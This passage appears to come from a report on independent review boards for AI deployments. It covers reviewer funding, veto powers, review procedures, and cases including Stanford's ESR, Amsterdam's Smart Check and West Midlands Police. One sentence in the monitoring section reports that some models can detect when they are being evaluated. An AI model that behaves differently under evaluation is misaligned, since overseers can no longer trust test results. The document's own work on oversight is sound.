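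Pay that is too high or too low can threaten independence. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with the two official meetings, plus travel. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work, and might be reluctant to lose that income. Unpaid service would exclude most people who live on benefits or hourly wages. A fixed daily rate that doesn't depend on the board's decisions seems about right, and a member affected by the deployments should be paid as much as a professor.

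### Who pays for the reviewer

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. An AAA rating meant that an agency considered a security very safe. Kalkar and colleagues recount that if one agency would not give an AAA, the bank could take the security and its fee to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be generous, and securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings. Investors relied on these ratings until the housing market fell and the securities lost their value.

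Economists call this arrangement "issuer pays", because the organisation that issues the security pays for the judgement on it. The problem arises when a company both pays its reviewer and chooses it. A company that must pay but can't choose its reviewer can't reward a favourable one with more work. Commercial IRBs face similar pressure when drug companies choose among them.

Kalkar and colleagues look at five other arrangements for lessons:

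| Arrangement | Who pays | What protects independence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US overseer of company auditors (PCAOB) | Public companies and broker-dealers | The law compels payment | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| UK "skilled person" reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer | Sometimes the firm appoints the reviewer |
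| International Accord on garment workers' safety | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The money goes to a shared secretariat | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees assess projects independently of the funders | It relies partly on the industry it informs |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | An irrevocable trust holds the money | Meta decides whether to add more |

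Their own proposal combines several of these. A law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund before any evaluation, with fees based on the expected work. An administrator that neither the companies nor the verifiers control would select a verifier for each case, through competition or rotation. A company could object to a verifier with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose the replacement. Verifiers would be paid at milestones such as delivering the evidence, and would receive the same amount whether their findings were favorable or unfavorable. A protected reserve would cover retests that neither the funders nor the original evaluators could block.

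This would remove most of the reason to please a client. But it requires a law and shifts a lot of power to the administrator, whom companies will lobby. The administrator could also come to favour verifiers who cause little trouble. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the administrator's budget and fees, and that independent auditors check the fund every year.

A review board could use the same method. Deployers would pay the common fund a fee based on how much work a case takes, and if there are several boards, cases would rotate among them. Public agencies' fees would come from the service itself, so a legislature could instead fund their board directly for several years at a time, outside the budget of any agency it reviews.

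AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers who misjudge a risk lose their own money. This gives insurers a strong incentive to take care over accidents that lead to large claims. The incentive is weaker for harms such as the unfair rejection of a job applicant who never learns the reason, because insurers lose nothing when nobody sues. Insurance could work alongside a review board but would not replace one.

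### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board after several crises over what the company allowed on Facebook and Instagram. Users can appeal to the board when they think Meta wrongly removed or kept a post. According to Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring AI accountability*, the board is the only existing model in which an outside body can issue binding decisions for a technology company.

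A trust and a limited liability company stand between Meta and the members of its Oversight Board. Meta gives money to the trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds the limited liability company, which contracts with the members. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome decision. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. It had 21 members in 2026.

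The trust initially received $130 million over six years. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Two years later Meta cut the board's funding and reportedly planned more cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026). It then added $13 million, less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed a renewed commitment that secured operations through 2028. Meta may still stop paying after that, according to the TechYes item, which draws on the newsletter Platformer.

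The trust protects members from punishment for past decisions, but they can still worry about the next funding renewal. A member who rules against Meta in 2027 will know that the company must soon decide whether the board survives. This is a weakness even if no member votes differently because of it. The founding member who wrote in Just Security says that depending on Meta has not compromised the board, but also wants an industry-wide fund to replace Meta's funding. A levy that Meta could not cancel would be much safer than any promise to top up the trust.

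The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta. For example, it restored an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities that Meta had taken down. Its wider recommendations, such as a change to a rule, are advisory, but Meta must respond within 60 days. By mid-2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026). By the board's own count, Meta had fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

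This is a much better record than any advisory AI board has published. But the percentage is hard to interpret, because it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a major change in policy, and partial adoption could mean very little. Meta may have accepted the easiest three-quarters of the recommendations. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board has avoided the hardest and most controversial questions and has offered no meaningful way to measure its impact. The board's supporters can point out that one of its committees tracks and publishes what Meta does with each recommendation, so critics can at least check that.

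For AI, the largest difference is how much a company could lose from a binding decision. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring one video, while a company whose product is refused could lose years of work. The Oversight Board's record is good evidence that a company will accept an outsider's ruling on small matters after the fact, but it doesn't show that a company would accept a veto over a launch.

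Several members nevertheless want AI companies to adopt something similar. Yoshino and Lemos ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, members from around the world, and published reasons. They criticise Anthropic's trust because its governing agreement is not public and shareholders can override it in ways that are poorly understood. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) also draws on experience as a member to assess what effective AI oversight would need. The title compares a company that gives a board binding power before it has a tempting product to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens.

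Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models have also drawn criticism. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls the document "about vibes, not rights", and Yoshino and Lemos add that it has no enforcement mechanism. The whole Oversight Board joined them on October 1, 2026, with an open letter to people who build AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

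These writers know more than almost anyone about working inside such a body, but they have an interest in the conclusion. Bell (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The board's only funder may also leave after 2028. The writers' advice on terms and funding is sound regardless of who gives it. Their argument that the model has worked deserves more caution because they are assessing their own institution.

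### Advice, delay and veto

A board's power depends on what happens after it objects. If it can only advise, management may ignore its objections. Requiring a public response is an easy improvement. A welfare agency, for example, would have to explain why it wants to stop payments before anyone checks the cases its system flags, and journalists and legislators could challenge a poor explanation. A power to delay gives them time to do so before the system goes live. It also weakens managers' frequent argument that the launch date leaves no time for changes. But a patient organisation can wait until the delay ends, so only a veto protects people when management is determined to proceed.

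Sahoo and colleagues argue for a veto over military uses of AI research, and much of their argument applies elsewhere. When many people share responsibility for a project, each can say that someone else should have stopped it. Organisations that hold back lose money to competitors that don't. Ethics paperwork can also make people feel they have dealt with a problem when they have changed nothing.

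The paper's simple mathematical model illustrates the first two points. With *n* people in a chain, each of whom coordinates with probability *α*, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. For six people and a probability of 0.95, this is about 13%. Another equation compares the gains from being laxer than competitors with the reputation and costs that come with restraint. With the default values, everyone settles at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model assumes that a veto works, because it sets enforceability at 100% under a veto and restraint at whatever level the veto requires. The default values are also not measurements, so the verbal argument is more convincing than the equations.

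The main argument against a veto is that someone answerable for the whole result should decide. A manager must weigh the harm a system might do against the service it improves and the money it saves, and can lose their job for getting this wrong. Voters can remove a mayor but not a review board. Board members may also become too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful system they approved and seldom notice a useful one they refused. Kalkar and colleagues take a related position on verifiers: they want the regulators, courts and buyers who make the final decisions to treat verifiers' findings as "evidence, not verdicts".

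This argument is much stronger for elected officials than for companies. A company's managers answer mainly to its owners, who may profit from a hiring tool that treats some applicants badly. Elected officials answer to the public, although claimants are often too few or too unpopular to decide an election. A city council or legislature should therefore be able to override a review board, but only after publishing the board's reasons and holding a recorded public vote. The head of the agency that wants the system should not have that power.

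For companies, a refusal should stand unless an appeal body sends it back. Where no law requires this, a company can bind itself by contract with an outside board. Schuett and colleagues note that the board still couldn't force the company to obey, and that the company would at worst be liable for breach of contract. They mention a compromise in which the directors could override a decision if they reach the same majority as the board. This is useful mainly because an override would be hard to do quietly. If ten of fifteen board members voted to refuse, for example, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to go ahead.

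Sahoo and colleagues would allow a veto only in cases that meet thresholds set in advance, and would require collective decisions and a right of appeal. They admit that a veto would not fix deeper inequalities of power and that hostile actors might capture it. A board that can refuse a deployment should have to say what changes, if any, would win its approval, so that management can decide whether the use is still worthwhile.

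### Access, secrecy and publication

A company can mislead a board without lying, by sending good news first, delivering the error rates the night before the meeting, or burying them in a very long document. Schuett and colleagues advise combining sources, since management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative. They think internal auditors and outside assurance providers are probably the most objective. The board should therefore be able to talk to auditors, engineers and front-line staff without their managers present.

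To keep requests reasonable, Kalkar and colleagues want a verifier to write down beforehand what it needs to find out, which version of the system it will examine, whom the system affects and what evidence would settle the question. A company that objects to a request would have to offer an alternative. European law has a somewhat similar requirement: researchers who ask large platforms for data must show that the request is necessary and proportionate. A short plan of this kind would also stop board members from asking for every document simply because they can.

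Members can read sensitive material in a secure room or on a controlled computer system that doesn't allow copying, after a security check if the stakes justify one. Anyone who leaks trade secrets should face penalties. But a confidentiality agreement should cover only specific information, such as how a fraud score works, and never the board's conclusions. Otherwise the company could use the agreement to hide a refusal by the board.

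The board should publish its decisions on a fixed timetable, and management should have no power to stop it. The company could have two weeks to correct factual errors and point out secrets before the board publishes its decision, along with any unresolved disputes. Kalkar and colleagues also want unresolved disagreements to remain in the record. The AI Evaluator Forum adds that evaluators should disclose what access they had, which matters because a clean result means little if the company withheld the logs. The disappearance of Axon's reports suggests that the board should keep its reports on its own website.

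Members also need legal protection, especially on a voluntary board that no statute covers. Their contract should require the company to pay for their defence if someone sues them over a decision made in good faith, and should bar the company from suing them over such a decision. It should let them report suspected crimes to the authorities despite any confidentiality clause. A caseworker on the board may worry more about their employer than about a lawsuit, so the law or the contract should also forbid employers from punishing members for how they vote.

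## Carrying out a review, with two public-sector cases

A board with good members and real powers can still review a case badly. The Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* lists box-ticking among the risks of AI review boards. At every step, a board can complete the paperwork without testing anything. The welfare agency that wants to score claims for possible fraud can serve as an example.

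### The submission file

The agency first sends the board a file. About fifteen pages plus the test data should be enough, because busy members will only skim a longer one.

| Item | What the agency should provide | A weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which claims the score will flag, and what happens to them next | "Improve efficiency" |
| Alternatives | What random checks, simple rules or more caseworkers would achieve without AI | "The current process is outdated" |
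| Test results | Wrongful flags and missed fraud for each group, on the agency's own recent claims | One accuracy figure from the vendor |
| Affected people | How many claimants, how an error would hurt them, and what they told the agency | "All service users" |
| Human role | Who sees the score, how long they have, and how often they overruled it in trials | "A human makes the final decision" |
| Appeal route | How claimants learn about a flag, and who can restore a payment and how fast | A link to the complaints page |
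| Exit plan | Which results would make the agency stop, and how it would work without the software | "We will monitor performance" |

It is hard to get an honest entry on alternatives from a team that has spent a year on the software, so the board should ask for a numerical comparison. If checking one claim in twenty at random would find nearly as much fraud as the software, there is little reason to score everyone. The agency should also submit the file before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product or none.

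### From the first check to an appeal

A member of the board's staff checks that the file is complete and sends back a single list of anything missing. The check is more useful if the staff member also confirms that the agency tested the version it plans to run, not just that every heading has text under it. The staff member leaves the merits of the case to the board.

The chair then assigns two reviewers, one who knows the field and one who doesn't. Every member reads the file, but these two also work through the test data, and each writes down their concerns before talking to the other. Otherwise the board may rely on its statistician alone to interpret the results.

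The reviewers send written questions to the agency. The people who will use the score should help answer them, because a data scientist may not know what a caseworker does with a flag in practice. A slide presentation with ten minutes for questions is a poor substitute for written answers. One round is normally enough, with a second only if the answers reveal something new.

Meanwhile, the board hears from affected people. It should find these witnesses itself, for example through advice centres, and should pay them, give them a plain description of the system and let them speak privately. The process is weak if the agency chooses one satisfied claimant, who speaks after the members have made up their minds. Testimony can't establish how often the score is wrong, since five people with bad experiences are not a representative sample. But claimants can describe effects that error rates don't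 measure, such as how long their savings lasted when a payment stopped.

The agency's staff should leave before the members deliberate. The assigned reviewers present their views first. Lay members should speak next, before the remaining experts, so that they don't simply defer to expert opinion. The chair should not just ask whether anyone objects and record silence as agreement, because that isn't deliberation. Northeastern University advises settling the voting rules in advance, including the quorum, whether votes are anonymous, and whether any member can block approval.

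The board can approve the score, approve it with conditions, send it back for missing evidence or refuse it. It should explain in writing which facts decided the outcome and what would change it. Each condition should name an action, a responsible person and a date. "Monitor for bias" is too vague to act on. The board could instead require the agency to run the score on 2,000 claims without showing caseworkers the results, and report wrongful flags among disabled claimants by March 1.

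An appeal should go to people who took no part in the decision. The agency must keep the system off while it appeals a refusal. If claimants appeal an approval, the appeal body should be able to delay the launch when an error would be hard to undo.

| Step | Reasonable limit, in working days |
|---|---|
| Completeness check | 5 |
| Reviewers read the file and send questions | 10 |
| Agency answers | 10 |
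| Testimony | 20, alongside the two steps above |
| Hearing and deliberation | 5 |
| Written decision | 5 |
| Appeal | 20 to lodge it, 20 to decide it |

Without an appeal, this takes seven weeks, slightly longer than the 44 days that university IRBs averaged for a full review. The limits are a judgement about what paid members could manage. The clock should stop while the agency is late with its answers. If the board is late, it should explain why in public, but the system shouldn't be approved by default.

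### Questions for the board to answer

Most of the Common Rule's criteria for approving research carry over to AI with some rewording. A board could use these nine questions:

1. Is the purpose worthwhile, and would a simpler method achieve it nearly as well?
2. Do the test results come from this setting, and are they good enough for what staff will do with the output?
3. Has the deployer reduced the risks as far as it reasonably can?
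4. Are the remaining harms reasonable in relation to the benefits, and who gets each?
5. Does any group suffer many more of the errors, and can the deployer justify that?
6. Will people know about the system, and can they refuse it or quickly get a person to correct its result?
7. Do people who are under pressure or can't easily complain have extra protection?
8. What else could someone do with the system or its data, and which binding promises rule that out?
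9. Will anyone notice if it goes wrong, and can they switch it off?

The sixth question partly serves the purpose that consent serves in research. The eighth lets the board consider later effects, which IRBs should not consider under the Common Rule.

The third question often leads to the best solution. Suppose the fraud score would save £2 million a year but delay 300 honest claims by three weeks each. The board could ask why the agency stops paying people before it has investigated them, rather than debate at length whether the saving justifies the delay. If the agency kept paying during the investigation, it would lose some money to fraud but avoid most of the harm to honest claimants.

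Northeastern University suggests other standards, such as whether an impartial citizen would think the organisation had considered the ethical issues properly, which is a good check on the board's written reasons. Another, damage to the organisation's brand, is reasonable for a company's internal committee but wrong for an independent board, because a harm that nobody hears about doesn't damage the brand.

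### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The best-measured procedure of this kind reviews research proposals, not deployments. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to consider risks to society that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. Researchers seeking a grant from a large AI institute at the university must submit a statement about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also say what principles their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies those principles. The designers added this second requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely.

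The ESR reviews the proposals the institute has picked for funding, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete. Bernstein and colleagues chose this point because researchers often need funding, while most AI research at Stanford never goes to an IRB. For a deployment, the equivalent would be when a finance department approves a purchase.

At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their level of concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The chairs then communicate with the researchers, partly so that panellists don't damage relations with their colleagues. The ESR can recommend against funding a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

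In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16 (39%): all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every proposal. Panellists raised a new issue on 26 of the 35 small grants.

Some of the resulting promises were better than others. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software might do this most easily by focusing on students who were unlikely to drop out anyway, and the team agreed to work with experts in educational equity throughout the project. Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. That team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in all its papers, which may influence other researchers but won't stop an employer who buys a product based on the work.

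Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied. The ESR had influenced their project's design, according to 58% of respondents and 67% of those it had asked for a response. All respondents were willing to submit to the ESR again, although 37% of those who had passed without a further round would do so only if required.

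These are the researchers' own reports, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to the programme because of the ESR and may have been unusually keen on it. If the process had no influence on the twelve projects that didn't respond, the 58% would fall to roughly 38%. The interviews are more informative. Of the sixteen researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole approach around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely started, while one said the panel's concerns came too late because the team had already collected its data. The study didn't examine whether the finished technology harmed fewer people. The panel also had no community members, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

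By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. When a risk is as common as bias, the form should include a question about it so that the panel can spend its time on less obvious risks. Stanford's form now includes prompts about common concerns, which researchers had requested in the first-year interviews.

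Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring the process, several big technology companies were using it as a model, and the European Commission's ethics service was learning from it. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, suggest that researchers who test AI in clinical trials make similar commitments. This spread is good evidence that people find the procedure workable, which is a much lower standard than preventing harm.

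### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what a review board would have asked for, and still abandoned its system. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* recounts how biased algorithms had already victimised innocent people in the Dutch government's fight against benefit fraud. The city wanted to show it could do better. From 2021 it worked on Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for further investigation.

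Some other agencies had done far less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, which investigates such systems across Europe, that the city had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam did run such tests, and revised the model when they showed bias, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city wrote that Smart Check used 15 data points and had learned from historical data. It also wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on "almost all sensitive characteristics", such as age and nationality, and was better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether using the model was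 better for residents.

In the pilot, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. The Pulitzer Center reported that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot phase, had believed the promising early results vindicated the team's approach. The pilot may have differed from those results because historical data reflect whom staff used to investigate, so a model can look fair on old files and behave differently with new applicants. A pilot on live applications is the obvious way to check for this difference.

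But a pilot needs to be large enough to give a clear answer. In an invented example, a pilot covers 500 women and 500 men, and the model flags 12% of the women and 9% of the men. The standard error of that three-point gap is about 1.9 points, so the gap could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size, the city would need about 1,600 people of each sex. Before the pilot begins, a board should agree on the sample size and on which results would end the project, because otherwise a team that likes its model can dismiss a bad result as noise.

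The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council concerned with work, participation and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. But people can help improve a system they would rather not have. A board should first ask affected people whether they want the system, then ask how it should be designed, and record the two answers separately.

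Hans de Zwart of Bits of Freedom, the main Dutch digital rights organisation, objected to the very idea of having an algorithm assess every welfare application. According to Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, he nearly fell off his chair when he heard of the city's plan in February 2023, after almost two years of informally advising the city. Advisers need to hear about a project early enough to question its purpose.

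A pilot, not a committee, caught the remaining bias in Smart Check. A board could have insisted on the pilot, but it would have contributed most by asking at the start whether the city should score applicants at all. After the city dropped the model, staff presumably went on choosing which applications to investigate, and by the city's own account they treated most groups less equally than the model did. A board that reviews only AI would have had no reason to examine the staff's choices.

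### The West Midlands Police committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has had an outside committee review its prediction tools since 2019. The committee advises the chief constable and the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. Its members include lay people, representatives of the police and the commissioner, and academics in law, computer science and ethics. The commissioner's website has listed fourteen members, led by Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University. The members are unpaid and meet every three months. Most of their papers and minutes are public.

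The force's Data Analytics Lab presents its projects to the committee, ideally with a senior officer who can explain how the police would use them. The committee can advise approval, approval with minor or major changes, or rejection. It can also ask for more information or advise on whether to continue a project already in use. The chief constable makes the decision.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the committee's influence using its documents and 26 interviews. Oswald has chaired the committee from the start and Paterson-Young is also a member, so this is partly a self-assessment. However, some of the best evidence comes from people with no reason to flatter the committee. One police interviewee complained that finished products went unused because staff were waiting for the committee's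 "permission", which the force didn't need.

The committee's clearest success was its review of a national project to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. The team offered predictions that were 54% accurate, and members repeatedly said this wasn't good enough for police to act on. The team shelved the project, partly because of that objection. The figure also turned out to be inflated by a coding error, which the committee hadn't found. Members had already judged even the inflated figure too low.

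Members also improved a model for managing known offenders, which estimates the chance that someone will move on to more harmful crimes within two years. They asked whether its inputs could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, and the Lab tested this and concluded that they couldn't. Because of the committee's concerns, the Lab also removed records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. One police interviewee said the changes hadn't made the model less accurate.

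But the committee seems to have missed a more basic problem. In an internal evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022, the model was 92% accurate, yet only 38% of the people it flagged went on to more harmful crimes. The evaluation's other figures imply that about 54 of every 1,000 offenders would go on to such crimes, and that the model would flag about 41 of them, along with 66 people who would not. Its accuracy was high mainly because most offenders don't go on to such crimes and the model correctly left most of them unflagged. The 38% was lower than in earlier tests, but the committee's minutes record no comment on the drop. A rebuilt version did better at first. A board should always ask how many flags are wrong, because overall accuracy can be falsely reassuring.

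The committee paid closer attention to wording. For a project on modern slavery, the police wrote that there were "no plans" to share the model's output with immigration authorities. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), members pointed out that this was not a commitment. The police replied that the wording was meant to make clear that this was a police tool. Someone who has escaped forced labour but has no visa has good reason to want a firmer commitment.

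Oswald and colleagues also found gaps in the procedure. The committee often gave its advice in a standard form without reasons, so the Lab had to work out the committee's concerns from the minutes and sometimes got them wrong. No public record systematically shows whether the force followed the advice. There was no clear rule for bringing tools back to the committee after they went live. Members complained that they couldn't judge a model without knowing what officers would do with it, and community representatives were often unsure what the committee was for.

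Police interviewees also thought some questions were outside the committee's remit. When members doubted whether the force should be using drones, one interviewee thought the chief constable had already decided that, and the committee's job was to advise on how. A board that can discuss only how to use a technology cannot settle whether to use it, which is the question people outside the force care about most.

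### The match that never happened

In October 2025 the force was preparing for a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On October 16, a local safety advisory group advised Aston Villa not to give any tickets to visiting fans. After public criticism, the group planned to reconsider the matter on October 24, and the force wrote a report for that meeting. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

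The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and Members of Parliament (MPs) that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) says another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Guildford then admitted this in a letter to MPs (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*) and stepped down in January 2026. In August the police complaints body, the IOPC, announced an investigation into the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

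The match that Copilot invented wasn't in the briefings the group heard before its original advice, so the fans' ban can't be attributed to Copilot. The report also contained errors that Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, did not trace to AI. It said, for example, that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, but Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. Cooke thought confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Some of the material had also bypassed the unit that normally checks intelligence.

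The ethics committee was unlikely to catch any of this. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) gives it the job of advising on ethical issues arising from the Data Analytics Lab's work. An employee's search with an office assistant isn't a Lab project, and no committee could review every search anyway.

A board could review the general rules for using such an assistant. It might require a named person to find any claim from Copilot in an original source before it goes into an official report. If the force had followed this rule, it would have caught the West Ham match in a few minutes. But the force already had a unit for checking intelligence, and the people writing the report didn't put everything through it.

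The problem extends beyond one force. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (October 2026) reported that a senior officer in Derbyshire was under investigation for allegedly using the assistant to make decisions in criminal cases. Staff can start using a general-purpose assistant to make decisions without buying anything or starting a project, so a board may receive no submission to review.

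## Following up after approval

Systems that a board has approved can drift into new uses, just as office assistants do when staff start using them for decisions without telling anyone. Unlike a clinical trial, which follows a written protocol, enrols a planned number of people and then ends, an AI deployment has no planned end. The developer replaces the model every few months, staff find new uses for its output, and another department asks to use it. A welfare agency might buy a fraud score to choose which claimants to phone, and two years later be using it to stop payments without anyone having formally decided to.

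Replacing the model inside an AI system can greatly change its error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a test of an AI agent that checks hypotheses against data. The agent was supposed to report nonexistent effects at most 10% of the time. It did so 8.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% of the time with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model.

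More testing before launch wouldn't solve this. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that pre-launch tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. They found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few established methods for doing it. Who should monitor, and how often, are still open questions.

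### What an approval should cover

An approval should state which version, purpose and setting it covers and when it expires. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers also record the excluded uses, the data and outside tools the system relies on, who makes the final decision, and which parts nobody examined. Listing the unexamined parts stops a deployer from later presenting a narrow approval as a broad one.

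If the board hasn't renewed an approval by its expiry date, the deployer should have to stop using the system, unless it applied for renewal on time and the board hasn't decided yet.

Continuing review, the repeated review of an approved use while it runs, can overwhelm a board. If a board approves 80 uses a year and all of them keep running, it will have 80 renewals in its second year and 240 in its fourth, on top of new cases. The board's staff should therefore handle most renewals. They can compare the year's results with the conditions of approval and send members only the cases with bad results, missing data or a changed purpose.

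### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan that medical device makers can submit along with an AI product to get later updates authorised in advance. The plan lists the specific changes the maker expects to make, the tests each change must pass, with pass marks set beforehand, and the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

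The plan has legal force even though the guidance is non-binding. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission before the maker introduces it.

A review board could sort changes to the fraud score in a similar way:

| Change | What the agency must do |
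|---|---|
| Fix a display error or a security hole | Record it |
| Retrain the same model on newer claims | Run the agreed tests, go ahead if it passes, and tell the board |
| Switch to a different model or add a data source | Get a fresh review first |
| Use the score on a new group of claimants | Get a fresh review first |
| Let the score stop payments instead of prompting a phone call | Get a fresh review first, even if the software is identical |

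The middle category works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. A plan that allowed "improvements to the model" would let the vendor make almost any change.

Testing every update separately also lets the risk of approving a bad one build up. Suppose every version a vendor proposes is too error-prone, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test anyway. After 20 proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sun and colleagues set a total risk for the system's lifetime and divide it among the updates. The first update gets about 61% of the risk set aside for updates, the second 15% and the third 7%, so the total stays within the limit however many updates there are. Because later versions get smaller shares, they have to pass stricter tests.

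The method was tested on an AI analyst that decided whether a shopping app should launch new features. The target was to launch a useless feature no more than 5% of the time. The method cut that rate from as high as 18.3% to at most 4.4%, and the analyst kept most of its ability to spot useful features. But the guarantee covers only the situations in the simulated data, and shoppers are much easier to simulate than all the ways a poor household's income can change.

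### Independent people watching the results

Since the early 1960s, some clinical trials have had a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who examine the results while the trial is running. In 1967, advisers to the National Institutes of Health recommended such committees because the people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

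The committee and the trial's sponsor agree beforehand on when the committee will look at the data and which results would justify stopping. If the results cross one of these boundaries, the committee usually recommends stopping, but it can use its judgement if other results complicate the matter. It can also recommend changes or a temporary suspension. The FDA advises that stopping a trial for harm should usually take less proof than stopping it because the treatment works. An AI board should also require less proof of harm than of benefit, because claimants bear any harm that continues while the board waits for certainty.

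These committees also compare groups. In a trial of a diabetes drug, one heart attack reveals little about the drug, because people with diabetes have more heart attacks anyway. A higher rate among patients taking the drug than among those not taking it is much more informative. The welfare agency could get a similar comparison by assigning a random 5% of claims to caseworkers who don't see the score.

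The committees only advise, so the sponsor can ignore them. A deployment review board could avoid this by stating in its approval that crossing a boundary suspends the system unless the board votes otherwise.

For most trials, the FDA lets the sponsor decide whether to have a data monitoring committee. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the FDA's guidance, explains that the exception is emergency research done without every patient's consent, which must have an independent committee. Most people whom AI systems assess haven't consented either, which is a good argument for requiring independent monitoring of any use serious enough to reach the board.

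### An example with 32 wrongful flags

Suppose the board allows the fraud score to flag honest claimants in no more than 2% of cases, and investigators find 32 wrongful flags in the first 1,000 cases. (All these figures are invented.) If the true rate were 2%, the expected number would be 20, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. The result is 2.7 standard deviations above that, and chance would produce 32 or more wrongful flags less than 1% of the time.

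If the board had planned to check once, at 1,000 cases, it could reasonably infer that the score's error rate is over the limit. It would be less sure how far over, since rates from about 2.2% to 4.5% fit the data. It wouldn't know the cause. The vendor may have changed the model, or more people with irregular earnings may have started to claim. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If one faulty batch of employer records caused 15 of the flags, those claimants still suffered, but the count is a poor guide to the next 1,000 cases.

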